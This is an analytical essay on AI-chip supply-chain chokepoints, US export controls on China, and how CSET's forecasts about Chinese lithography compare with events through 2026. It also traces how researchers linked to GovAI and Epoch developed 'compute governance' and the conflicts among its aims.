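According to the same industry study, Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for processors below 10 nm and South Korea had the other 8%, leaving the United States with none. Khan and colleagues had counted the United States among three leaders because they included 10 nm chips, and Intel's were roughly equal to TSMC's 7 nm chips. The industry was asking Congress for fab subsidies at the time, and leaving out 10 nm chips made its case stronger.

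Jan-Peter Kleinhans and Nurzat Baisakova of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, wrote their October 2020 primer for European policymakers, who were then discussing technological sovereignty. They stressed that no region had every production step on its own territory, and that the division of labor had made the industry efficient and innovative but fragile. For a European reader, American control over design software is another dependency to worry about. ITIF (2020), a Washington technology policy think tank, agreed that self-sufficiency "cannot and should not be the goal" and wanted like-minded countries to share the work.

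Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* had two aims. The first was to keep China dependent on imported chips, so that democracies could refuse to supply them for military use or surveillance. The second was to keep production in friendly countries, partly so that nobody could tamper with the chips. A new fab in Arizona serves both aims. But they conflict when companies spread equipment production across many countries to make it safer or cheaper, because every additional country has to agree before anyone can cut off a buyer. CSET warned of this problem in a May 2022 report, *Preserving the Chokepoints*.

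The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, combined the aims in much the same way in its final report of March 2021. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. It was also alarmed that the country relied for its best chips on plants in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from China. That fear is in tension with the theory of leverage, because TSMC was both the strongest source of leverage over China and the one China could most easily threaten.

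### How many governments have to agree

Khan listed the smallest group of countries that could close each chokepoint, which is a more useful measure of concentration than market share. Some of the entries, with the position in January 2021:

| Item | Countries needed | Did rules already restrict China's access? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography tools | Netherlands | Yes |
| Immersion DUV lithography tools | Netherlands, Japan | No |
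| Advanced photoresist-coating machines | Japan | No |
| Wafer inspection tools | US, Japan | No |
| EUV and immersion photoresists | Japan, US, South Korea | Only for EUV |
| Chip design software | US | No |
| GPU designs | US | No |
| Fabrication at about 16 nm and below | South Korea, Taiwan, US | Only for some designs |

The United States is missing from the first three rows. It could act alone on design software and GPU designs, but these were less robust chokepoints. For lithography it needed the Dutch and the Japanese. The restriction on EUV tools dated from 2019, when the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, declined to renew ASML's license to ship one to China. Khan thought the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on sensitive exports, was too slow because it had 42 members, including Russia, and proposed a smaller group of chip-producing countries.

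Export controls imposed without allies had a poor record. When the United States restricted satellite exports on its own, foreign companies began making satellites for the customers that American firms had to turn away. The Huawei listing of 2019 had a similar effect. Khan therefore advised controlling an item only if all the producing countries joined in and China could not make it.

In December 2020, Chad Bown, a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, recounted the history of the 2018–2020 measures from the industry's side. American chipmakers had pushed for action against Japan in the 1980s but were reluctant participants in the conflict with China. Washington used relatively small, specialized makers of software and equipment against Huawei, one of the largest companies in the world, and these firms bore the costs of a policy they had not asked for. Bown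 also pointed to Singapore's importance as an exporter of chipmaking equipment, which Khan cited as a reason for controls to cover machines that American companies build abroad.

Suppliers had a financial interest in this debate, since Applied Materials earned 29% of its revenue in China, Intel 27% and Nvidia 24%. That doesn't make them wrong about the costs, because gross margin pays for research as well as profit, and a company that loses it for long will fall behind competitors who kept their customers. Khan took this concern seriously and proposed public research money as compensation, which would also give allied governments a reason to join. The main disagreement was over how long the losses would last, and nobody had good evidence on that in 2021.

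### Concentration in 2026

The supply chain for AI chips is still concentrated, at some points more so than the CSET studies described. Epoch AI reports that TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and that the other main chokepoints are ASML's EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory.

ASML's position hasn't changed, and TSMC's has become stronger. Analysts often credit TSMC with about 90% of the world's advanced capacity, although Epoch AI warns that this number may include 7 nm, while nearly all current AI chips use smaller nodes. Samsung and Intel still run advanced fabs and could take over some of TSMC's work in a long emergency, but a designer can't send them the same files because each design fits one company's process. TSMC's Arizona plant, which Khan mentioned when TSMC announced it, has opened and makes 4 nm chips. Epoch AI puts the median price of a 5 nm wafer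 at $17,500, very close to the 2020 model's figure.

High-bandwidth memory is the chokepoint missing from the 2021 map. Manufacturers package this fast, stacked memory together with the processor, and without it AI chips would be idle much of the time because data would arrive too slowly. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The same companies already led the market for ordinary working memory in 2019, but Khan and colleagues regarded memory as a commodity in which producers competed mostly on price, and thought its design was unlikely to remain a major chokepoint for China. They described the slow connections between processors and memory in their pages on packaging, but did not connect that problem to their assessment of memory. South Korea, which appeared in their list mainly as a place with advanced fabs, now also has influence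 over the supply of a part that every leading AI chip needs.

Nvidia dominates the market for data-center GPUs, but its designs are a weaker chokepoint than TSMC's fabs by the definition above. Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centers, AMD sells competing GPUs, and Huawei has designed its own AI chips since before the controls. TSMC makes nearly all the non-Chinese alternatives, and they use memory from the same three suppliers, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to one of them still depends on the same companies further up the chain.

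Nvidia matters more for the monitoring side of the theory. Its sales records cover a large share of the world's AI chips, and those of a few other designers cover most of the rest. TSMC's order books are more complete, but they show only who designed a chip and how many the designer ordered, not where the chips ended up.

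## Controlling equipment or chips: the forecast about Chinese production and its outcome

The CSET researchers who mapped the chip supply chain wanted Washington to restrict China's access to chipmaking machines but let it keep buying most finished chips, including AI chips. In October 2022 the US government instead restricted the best AI chips along with American chipmaking equipment, while Chinese fabs went on buying Dutch lithography machines for years. The researchers had also forecast what China could make with and without foreign machines, so their advice can be checked against events.

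### Why restrict the machines first

In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, the letter that also rejected controls on software, Matheny (2019) predicted that restricting AI chips would prompt import substitution, with China replacing the chips it could no longer buy with its own. A new chipmaker has trouble finding customers as long as they can buy a better foreign chip. A ban leads those customers to buy from the new chipmaker, which gains money and experience, while the exporting country loses sales and eventually influence. Matheny added that most exported chips went to harmless uses, and that a country that keeps selling them can still use its position as a supplier later.

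Matheny saw equipment differently because it was so hard to make. One set of the newest lithography equipment cost $120 million, the equipment for a whole fab typically cost more than $10 billion, and the machines were too big and fragile to smuggle easily. Matheny wrote that existing export controls on equipment had not led to import substitution.

This last point was weaker than it looked, because the existing controls blocked few sales. Flynn noted in 2020 that the government usually granted licenses for machines a generation or two behind the newest, and Khan wrote in a footnote in December 2019 that licenses were "often granted". If most sales go through, nobody has much reason to build a substitute. The experience before 2019 was therefore little evidence of how China would respond to a strict ban.

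Flynn's main addition was an argument about the order of the controls. If Washington restricted chips before chipmaking machines, China would buy the machines and make the chips itself. If Washington restricted the machines first, China would have to keep buying AI chips from companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and Washington could then forbid particular uses and users.

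In January 2021 Khan turned this into a decision tree:

1. Deny Chinese fabs the machines, materials and software they need to make advanced chips.
2. If that fails or proves politically impossible, restrict design software and licensed designs instead, to slow Chinese chip designers.
3. If either of these works, China still has to import advanced chips. Refuse them to the military, the supercomputing centers and human-rights abusers, and allow sales for ordinary commerce.

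Khan favored continuing the sales mostly for financial reasons. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Beijing's subsidies to its own chip industry were about $15 billion. A broad ban would have hurt American chipmakers badly and sent some of that money to their Chinese competitors. Khan also wanted exporters to report who bought AI chips and how many, and cloud companies to vet their largest customers, so that continued trade would also give governments information.

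Khan considered a ban on lithography machines alone. This would be simple, because a fab that can't print a given node has no use for the other machines on that production line. But China could respond by putting billions of dollars a year into that one kind of machine. Banning other kinds too would force China to solve many hard problems at once, and would show the Dutch and Japanese that American companies were also giving up sales.

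The plan had two weaknesses. Restricting new machines does little to limit the supply of chips over the next few years, which would be the greater worry for someone who expects dangerous AI soon. The plan also needed the Chinese government to accept a dependence that Americans openly intended to exploit, and a government that sees its fabs cut off has good reason to distrust its chip suppliers too.

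### The TaihuLight example

Matheny and Flynn, both at CSET, relied on one historical case. In Matheny's account, which Flynn repeated, export controls in 2016 stopped Intel from shipping its Xeon processors to China for the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. China used its own SW26010 processor instead, and less than a year and a half later the TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world, a title it held for two years. Matheny estimated that the ban cost Intel hundreds of millions of dollars, which went to the Chinese processor industry.

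The dates can't be right. TaihuLight took first place in June 2016, so a ban that year would have left at most six months to replace the processors. Matheny's references include an April 2015 article about the Intel ban. Intel told The Register (2015) that the Commerce Department informed it in August 2014 that it needed a license for certain projects with the Chinese company Inspur, and then refused the license. *五家超级计算机领域的中国企业/机构被美国列入实体名单* (2019), a note to clients from the law firm Winston & Strawn, dates the blacklisting of China's National University of Defense Technology to February 2015.

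The refused chips were also for different computers, Tianhe-2 and Tianhe-1A, which American officials believed China used for work on nuclear explosions, according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* reports that Tianhe-2, which the defense university developed, was then the fastest computer in the world and ran entirely on Intel chips. The SW26010 came from another organization, a chip design center in Shanghai. The United States did not blacklist that center until 2021, when it listed the center with six others, according to Digital Watch's *USA adds seven Chinese supercomputing entities added to export control list*.

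TaihuLight debuted sixteen months after the 2015 blacklisting. That is very little time to design a processor, manufacture it in quantity and assemble a record-breaking machine, so the project had probably started well before the ban, though the ban may have added money or urgency.

Tianhe-2 is a better example. When the news broke, Electronics360's *Intel Blocked From Supplying Chinese Supercomputer* (2015) predicted that the ban would stimulate Chinese processor development, and the machine's developers later replaced its Intel accelerators with Chinese-designed ones. But a supercomputer is a poor guide to a whole industry, because a government can pay any price for one machine, while AI companies need hundreds of thousands of affordable chips a year and software their programmers can use.

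Flynn added that Chinese fabs may have made the SW26010 with imported equipment, which a special American program let approved buyers receive. If so, the case fits the advice to restrict equipment first well, because an equipment ban might have stopped China from making the substitute. The case still doesn't show that the ban on Intel chips caused China to make the SW26010.

### The forecasts and their conditions

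In December 2019, Khan made two unconditional forecasts and one conditional one, and added others in January 2021. *Chinese Chipmakers Look Inward for Equipment Suppliers* (2021), by the market research company CCS Insight, was much more optimistic about China.

| Forecast | Made | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| China "very likely" fails to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade | December 2019 | None |
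| China is likely to rely on American and allied equipment for "at least the next decade" | December 2019 | None, but Khan called the analysis preliminary |
| China's fabs "eventually become limited to, at best, the 90 nm node" | December 2019 | No access to advanced lithography tools from the Netherlands and Japan, or to advanced deposition, etching and process-control tools from the US and Japan |
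| China's fabs can get no further than 7 nm | January 2021 | No EUV tools |
| China makes no commercial EUV tool for at least a decade, and may never | January 2021 | The timing depends on what the US, its allies and China do |
| China may be moving toward all-domestic 14 nm production by the end of 2022 | October 2021 (CCS Insight) | None |

Khan expected imported machines to last for years, but forecast that China would eventually be left with roughly what its own industry could build. The 90 nm figure reflected a lithography tool that the Chinese company SMEE was developing, though Khan saw little evidence that the tool was reliable. AI chips made at 90 nm would have been much slower than the leading ones.

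In 2021 Khan also said that a serious ban would require, besides the agreement of the other producing countries, that officials presume every license application should be denied and that Congress check that they did. Khan thought a ban covering machines for 28 nm or 16 nm and below would hold up best. A ban starting at 45 nm would be bolder but less effective at first, since China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, already had a lot of capacity at 40 nm.

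### The machines kept arriving

The condition for the 90 nm forecast was not met. According to Caixin Global's *China Becomes World's Biggest Buyer of Chip Equipment in 2020, Says SEMI* (2021), China was the world's largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2020, ahead of Taiwan, which spent $17.15 billion. In March 2021, Beijing exempted chipmakers' machinery imports from tax.

Chinese fabs still could not buy EUV machines, but they could buy the previous generation, immersion DUV. The Netherlands began requiring licenses for its more advanced immersion DUV machines in September 2023. Chinese fabs then bought large numbers of an older ASML model, the NXT:1980i, which still needed no Dutch license. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended the requirement to that model, but it still approved some sales case by case.

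In September 2026 the Center for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese-owned fabs had imported about 343 immersion machines since 2012, including some 270 of the NXT:1980i. They bought about 90 of these in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion in total. Saif Khan, one of the estimate's two authors, had since worked on chip policy in the White House and the Commerce Department. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* reports that Khan and Nicholas Brown, a former export-control official, now want a complete ban on selling immersion machines to China.

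Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* found the total plausible but noted that nobody can reconstruct the yearly numbers from ASML's accounts. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so China would have bought about 70% of them. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, supports the estimate. SpaceWar reports that the investigation found China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. ASML has attributed part of its high Chinese sales in 2024 to late deliveries of old orders.

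The committee also found that the rules kept DUV machines from particular Chinese companies but let others in the country buy them. Khan and Brown warn that a fab can buy a machine for old nodes and later use it for advanced chips, move parts to a restricted plant, or ship half-finished wafers from one plant to another. In 2021 Khan had thought such diversion unlikely for the equipment used alongside lithography, because it had no precedent in China. Khan had also expected Beijing to respond by limiting raw materials, working harder to build its own technology, and penalizing foreign companies, but not by stockpiling machines before the rules tightened.

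### What Chinese fabs made with them

An NXT:1980i can print features of about 38 nm in a single exposure, which is far too coarse for a 7 nm chip. ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce* describes multi-patterning as chipmakers' response to this limit of immersion lithography. They split one dense pattern into several simpler ones and print them one after another on the same layer, with the lines of each falling between the lines of the last. The exposures have to line up almost perfectly, and the NXT:1980i can align them to within about 2.5 nm. But each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of ruining the chip, so finer patterns raise costs and lower yields (the share of chips that work).

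SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips by July 2022, when analysts found one in a machine for mining bitcoin. In September 2023 analysts found another in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. By the end of 2025 SMIC was making a denser phone processor for Huawei, using a process that still fell short of TSMC's 5 nm process. Khan's forecast that China could get no further than 7 nm without EUV was roughly right for several years and is now slightly out of date.

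TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019, but American rules ended that business in 2020. According to ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, Huawei took until 2022 to produce a slightly improved version, the 910B, in mainland China. The next version, the 910C, was due in 2025, and analysts expected it to match Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

Estimates of how many chips Huawei can make differ widely. A Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that it could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, expected China's DUV machines to be able to print millions of high-end dies (the pieces of silicon that become chips) in 2026. Each Huawei 910C contains two dies, so even two million good dies would be enough for a million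 chips, five times the official maximum for 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations projected in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output would be about 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

These forecasters had opposite reasons to skew their numbers. People who want to ban DUV machines have an interest in stressing how much China can make with them, while people who oppose selling Nvidia's chips to China, as the council's analyst did, have an interest in stressing how little. But the figures also measure different things, because a machine can print dies that don't work or that have no suitable memory to go with them.

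A shortage of lithography machines probably isn't what limits Huawei's chip production. Khan and Brown estimate that one NXT:1980i, in a fab with enough other equipment, could support production of more than 100,000 chips equivalent to the 910C every year. At that rate, two machines would have been enough for everything the Commerce Department thought Huawei could make in 2025, and China had imported about 270. Many of those machines print memory or ordinary chips, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

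Yield and memory are more likely limits. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield of Huawei's newest AI chips at about 40%, double the figure a year earlier. Khan and Brown say that the NXT:1980i can be used to make HBM2 and HBM2e, two older generations of high-bandwidth memory, but Nvidia's H100 already used the next generation in 2022. Huawei therefore depends on memory that China can't yet make well. Khan's 2021 map did not identify memory as a lasting chokepoint.

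*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, said in October 2026 that Chinese chipmakers still relied on DUV. Huawei is also trying to improve its chips by shortening the connections inside and between them. It claims that this will give it a transistor density by 2031 comparable to that of a 1.4 nm process, but nobody outside Huawei has confirmed that the plan will work.

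### China's own machines

Chinese toolmakers have gained ground, but not in lithography, which CSET thought mattered most. Yole Group estimates that Chinese companies supplied over 30% of the country's equipment for deposition, etching and polishing in 2025, about 12% for measurement and inspection, and less than 5% for lithography. Most of their lithography tools were for packaging chips rather than printing them. Two CSET analysts concluded in *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says* that lithography "remains the critical chokepoint".

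In 2024, China's industry ministry publicized domestic DUV machines that did not use immersion. Jamestown Foundation's *MIIT Overhypes Lithography Breakthrough* judged them 18 years behind ASML in how precisely they aligned one layer with the next. Production of Chinese immersion machines began in 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, July 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* repeats one anonymous source's claim that the maker is a state-owned company founded in 2023 with about $1 billion in capital.

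*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026) puts China's output at five lithography machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. At that pace China would need almost 70 years to build as many immersion machines as it has imported. The pace will surely rise, but CCS Insight's forecast has failed, because an all-Chinese 14 nm production line needs immersion tools that no Chinese company was producing in 2022. Khan's two unconditional forecasts from 2019 have held for the first seven of their ten years.

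The 90 nm forecast is harder to judge. If China lost all foreign machines, a few working Chinese-made immersion tools could in principle let it make chips well below 90 nm, so Khan's forecast now looks too pessimistic about China's small-volume production. But whether the forecast was wrong also depends on where the tools' parts come from. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* had called catching up "not impossible" and listed imported components, such as specialized light sources, among the things that would help.

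In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed reports that China had built a prototype EUV machine by reverse-engineering older ASML tools. By August 2026 it had made no chips, according to James. That autumn, a company founded by a team from Tsinghua University showed a prototype of the light source, a major component of an EUV machine. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) says the company's low-power model produces more than 15 watts and that staff expected series production to take three to five years. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* notes that ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018 and that its finished machines contain parts from more than 800 suppliers. It would be surprising if China had a commercial EUV machine before 2031, the earliest date in Khan's forecast.

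### Did the controls speed China up?

ITIF argues that by cutting American companies off from Chinese customers, Washington gave Chinese companies both a reason to replace American chips and a market for the replacements. This applies Matheny's 2019 argument to later events. ITIF also agrees with CSET about the remedy. It argues that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish," and praises the allied restrictions on advanced equipment for that reason.

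The opposing argument is that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* traces the priority on lithography to a national science plan that predates the American controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists the targets that the Made in China 2025 program set for domestic equipment. On this view, the controls slowed an existing effort by taking away foreign help.

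The old targets allow a rough test, because a China that the controls had sped up a great deal should be ahead of its earlier schedule:

| Target | Deadline | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Half of 90 nm lithography machines made in China | Before 2020 | Missed: in January 2021 no fab used SMEE's machines for mass production |
| Domestic immersion DUV machines | Before 2025 | Production began in 2026 |
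| Domestic EUV machines | Before 2030 | A prototype that had made no chips by August 2026 |

China is late on the first two targets and will probably be late on the third. These delays are evidence against any large acceleration in lithography. They do not prove that the controls slowed China down, since governments often set targets they can't reach, and the earliest deadline passed before most of the controls existed.

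State spending is better evidence for the other side. By ITIF's figures, national chip funds were growing anyway, from 139 billion yuan in 2014 to 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, but the use of the money changed. Of an initial $12.7 billion in subsidies that Khan examined, 65% went to fabs and only 8% to equipment and materials. After the American controls tightened, the third fund gave priority to chipmaking equipment. The controls seem to have led Beijing to invest in equipment, the weakness they targeted.

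The controls also helped Chinese toolmakers find customers. CSET had reported that these companies struggled to find fabs willing to help test and refine their machines, work that is essential to making them reliable. Fabs that fear losing their foreign suppliers have a good reason to help. Soha cites a forecast by the brokerage Bernstein that domestic companies' share of the Chinese equipment market will grow from 28% in 2026 to 52% in 2028.

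Lithography is the exception. Chinese fabs could still buy ASML's lithography machines and did so in record numbers. This fits the CSET theory that continued sales keep a buyer dependent, although lithography machines are also the hardest equipment to copy. But the same sales gave China the means to make 7 nm AI chips. Matheny and Flynn had been thinking of chip sales, which keep the buyer coming back for more. A machine keeps producing after it is sold, so preserving dependence by selling machines gives the buyer much more than selling chips does.

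Separating self-reliance from computing power resolves much of the disagreement. Self-reliance is the share of its chips that a country makes itself. A ban on foreign chips raises that share almost automatically, but it can also reduce the country's total computing power. Huawei's case shows both effects. Losing access to TSMC made it a customer of SMIC, and it then needed about two years to produce a chip only slightly better than the one it had. That can count as a success if the goal is to limit China's computing power over the next few years, but it is a reason to worry if the goal is to keep leverage for the 2030s. Flynn had raised this worry in advance, and it is more serious because chipmaking machines kept arriving in China after Washington restricted the chips.

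The 90 nm forecast may still be properly tested. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would put pressure on ASML's remaining trade with China, and Khan and Brown want the ban to cover spare parts and repairs at advanced fabs as well. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* that analysts saw American intervention as a greater danger to ASML than Chinese competition. ASML's sales to China were already falling, from 41% of its system revenue in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026. If sales and repairs both stopped, Chinese fabs would have to depend on domestic machines and their stockpile, which would take several years to wear out.

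## Who adopted the argument between 2020 and 2022, and for what ends

The CSET researchers wrote about chips mainly as an issue between states. Their studies were also read by members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good and often focus on the dangers of advanced AI. These readers worried less about China overtaking the United States than about anyone building a system that nobody could control, and they used CSET's analysis of the supply chain for different aims.

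### How the premises came together

Dafoe (2018) listed compute as one of many topics in *AI Governance*, the research program he set out for GovAI that August. He guessed that the main inputs to AI progress were compute, talent, data, insight and money, and asked whether anyone could measure them. He cited Hwang's paper and OpenAI's three-month-old estimate of the growth in training compute. He raised control over compute in a question about models for "closing AI research or assets (like compute)", but did not argue that compute would be easier to close off than anything else.

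Dafoe's agenda matters mainly for the problems it describes. He feared a race in which companies or countries neglect safety to get ahead, and he listed conditions that would make an international agreement to prevent such a race more likely. Two of these were that everyone can quickly check who is complying, and that the "breakout time", the time a cheater needs to gain a decisive advantage, is long. He thought AI looked worse than other technologies on both, but that technical work might help. He also described four kinds of international body, the strongest of which would control the dangerous material itself, as American officials proposed for nuclear technology in 1946.

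Sastry and colleagues later suggested chips as AI's equivalent of uranium. According to a summary of their paper from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, each item that nuclear suppliers have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies.

GovAI put most of the argument's premises together in June 2021 in *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021), a collection of its researchers' suggestions for people looking for a project. Under "Compute Governance ideas", Markus Anderljung wrote that powerful AI would probably need massive amounts of compute, and that compute was easier to govern than talent, ideas or data because it was detectable and few firms supplied it. He credited CSET's supply-chain study, a forthcoming text by Miles Brundage and an unpublished one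 by Shahar Avin, so the argument was already circulating privately.

The document is dated June 3, 2021, and contains the earliest dated use of "compute governance" that is easy to document. Lennart Heim's reference list dates it March 6, probably a misreading of 3/6.

Heim's own series did the most to turn the idea into a field of study. The opening post, *Transformative AI and Compute [Summary]* (2021), came out on September 23. Heim, an electrical engineer by training, had spent about 300 hours on the series during a summer fellowship at Stanford, and one of his two mentors worked at CSET. The series put the doubling time of training compute since 2012 at 6.2 months, based on 45 systems.

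On October 14, 2021, Heim presented compute governance as a subfield of AI governance in the third part, *Compute governance and conclusions*. Heim took the main reasons for governing compute from Anderljung and Carlier, and added that a few cloud companies own much of the hardware and that compute can be counted in a way that data and algorithms can't.

Heim also reported that people in AI governance agreed more about compute than about other subjects. They shared the goal of "restricting and regulating access to compute resources for less cautious actors", but had not agreed on any particular policy. This was an impression from conversations during one summer, and the phrase "less cautious" doesn't specify who decides which actors qualify. In a footnote, Heim thought it somewhat likely that governments would tighten export controls on AI hardware, and might legally classify it as a weapon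 within decades. The United States tightened its controls a year later.

In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim couldn't say how much of the growth in training compute came from bigger budgets and how much from better chips, because developers rarely published their compute use or spending. Heim expected university AI groups to need equipment budgets like those of particle physicists, but told a reader that this view would change if evidence showed that algorithms drove progress more than compute did.

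In August 2022, Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua brought the argument to competition lawyers in *Compute and Antitrust*, published on Verfassungsblog. They argued that antitrust scholars had written a lot about data and online platforms but had neglected compute. Regulators can measure and control a company's compute more easily than its data or talent. For example, a court that orders a company to sell a data center can be fairly sure the buyer will get it, but researchers transferred to a new owner can quit.

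Some of the post's figures are less useful than they look. It gives Intel 62% of the GPU market and Nvidia 20%, which makes sense only if the count includes the graphics built into ordinary computer processors, and a regulator could learn almost nothing about AI from such a count.

### Epoch, funders and career advice

Jaime Sevilla, Heim and five others founded Epoch, now Epoch AI, in April 2022. *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos et al., 2022), published on June 27, introduced it as an organization that would study trends in machine learning and forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. By the time it reported on its first year, Epoch had 13 staff and had added a more political aim, to study "which levers can be used to influence AI progress".

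Open Philanthropy funded Epoch with a grant of $1.96 million. *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists the grant under Open Philanthropy's program on risks from advanced AI and mentions forecasting and trends, but not controlling chips. Clearer statements that compute was a priority came after the American chip export rules of October 2022. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, published twelve tentative ideas for US policy, including tracking stocks of the best chips and licensing large clusters.

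80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that Open Philanthropy also funds, released a long interview that June titled *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*. 80,000 Hours wrote in the episode notes that limiting access to supercomputers "may represent our best shot" at keeping dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. The interview also covered the weaknesses of targeting compute.

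Within two years, Heim had gone from a summer fellowship to a job at GovAI and had helped found the main source of data on training compute. New fields often grow this way, but a student who took up the subject in 2023 would have found the same few people behind the reading lists, the data and the career advice.

### Five aims for one instrument

Heim, in *Transformative AI and Compute Reading List*, sorted compute governance into monitoring, restricting and promoting access. These are things to do with compute, and people wanted to do them for at least five different reasons:

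| Aim | What it asks of compute | Who wanted it early on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a national lead | Deny a rival the best chips, or the machines that make them | Khan and colleagues |
| Prevent misuse | Refuse large amounts to dangerous or careless users anywhere | Heim |
| Gain visibility | Know who has a lot of compute and what they do with it | Brundage and colleagues; Avin |
| Pace development | Limit the size or timing of training runs, including one's own | Few people before 2023 |
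| Widen research access | Give academics and others cheap computing time | Supporters of public research clouds |

Pacing hardly appears in the early texts. In 2021 Anderljung listed slower AI development as a possible drawback of making cloud companies responsible for their customers. Fischer and colleagues considered why the US government might use each of its powers over AI, and found that it might want to strengthen American industry, weaken a rival's, learn about AI projects or secure the technology for its own use. They didn't include safety because they had asked only about national security. People who hoped that chip controls would make AI safer were therefore relying on officials with other goals.

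The conflict between denial and visibility worried Anderljung most. He expected the United States to benefit from its hold on the supply chain mainly by keeping China dependent on it and tracking where the chips went. It would lose both benefits if China built its own industry. Anderljung therefore wanted the government to use the controls sparingly, but he guessed that American policymakers would "find it very difficult not to over utilize the tool". He also asked whether the United States could credibly promise to leave civilian companies alone. The October 2022 rules were overuse by his standard.

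A national lead and pacing conflict in a less obvious way. One argument for a lead is that a developer far ahead has time to stop and test its systems, while one barely ahead doesn't. Dafoe called this plausible, but he wanted researchers to check it and cited an economic model in which competitors race hardest when they are far apart. Even if the argument is right, the benefit depends on the leader choosing to use its lead for caution, and export controls don't require American companies to do that.

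If the leader wants a rival to slow down as well, it has to negotiate. A limit on training compute could make the shortage permanent for a country that already has too few chips, and that country has good reason to distrust a government that has spent years trying to hold back its industry. Some people would answer that the controls give Washington something to bargain with, since it could offer to lift them in return for an agreement. This could work, but only if American officials are willing to give the controls up, and the offer becomes less attractive each year as Chinese production grows.

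Preventing misuse also requires countries to cooperate. Anderljung gave the example of Parler, a social network that Amazon's cloud business dropped after people used the site to organize the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about a month and then found another host. If one country's cloud companies refused to serve an AI developer, the developer could similarly go abroad. Anderljung thought this would happen often enough to require global rules, and he worried that export controls would make such rules harder to reach by tying compute governance so closely to national security.

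Wider research access fits poorly with all the other aims. Supporters of "compute funds" wanted governments to give academics computing time to do advanced research and examine companies' work. Anderljung asked why a government shouldn't give researchers money instead. Two possible answers are that compute is cheaper in bulk and that universities make it hard to buy. But academics compete for citations, and may get more of them by hiring a postdoctoral researcher. A fund also puts more people to work on large models, which works against pacing, though the amounts of compute are tiny compared with what the big companies use. A fund helps with visibility if the academics study how the companies' models behave.

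Heim's conclusions contain a similar tension. One recommendation was that more engineers join safety-minded organizations and help them deploy "gigantic models". That is reasonable if careful developers should stay in the lead, but it also speeds up frontier AI development.

Antitrust conflicts with the argument's reliance on a few firms controlling the supply. A regulator can monitor AI development more easily when there are only a few companies to watch, while a competition authority wants more of them. The conflict is limited, because an antitrust case against a cloud company would not change ASML or TSMC, and nobody expects a court to create a second maker of EUV machines.

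A more practical problem is that agreements between rivals, including agreements about safety, draw scrutiny under competition law. Belfield and Hua discussed a possible agreement among chipmakers to build security features into AI chips. They thought a well-structured deal could be lawful, but a badly designed one might shut out newcomers.

### Who would hold the power

People have objected from the start that controlling compute gives too much power to whoever controls it. Dafoe's list of catastrophic risks began with "robust totalitarianism", in which advanced AI lets rulers watch and manipulate everyone. He also acknowledged that preventing other disasters might require centralized control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. He asked researchers to find the least intrusive arrangement that would work.

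Sastry and colleagues proposed five safeguards. Governments should leave small-scale computing alone, protect privacy when they monitor, use compute controls only where it makes sense to act before harm occurs, regularly review which hardware they control, and give the people affected legal protections. LCFI stresses that the controls would cover very little hardware. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centers, so game consoles would not need to be inspected.

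This is a good answer as long as dangerous abilities need a lot of compute. As they come to need less, a regulator has to choose between accepting the danger and monitoring universities and mid-sized companies, and eventually individuals. The safeguard that leaves small users alone increasingly conflicts with the aim of preventing misuse, and none of the other four safeguards fixes that. Monitoring only the leading developers avoids the problem, which is a reason to prefer it to promising to keep dangerous abilities out of everyone's hands.

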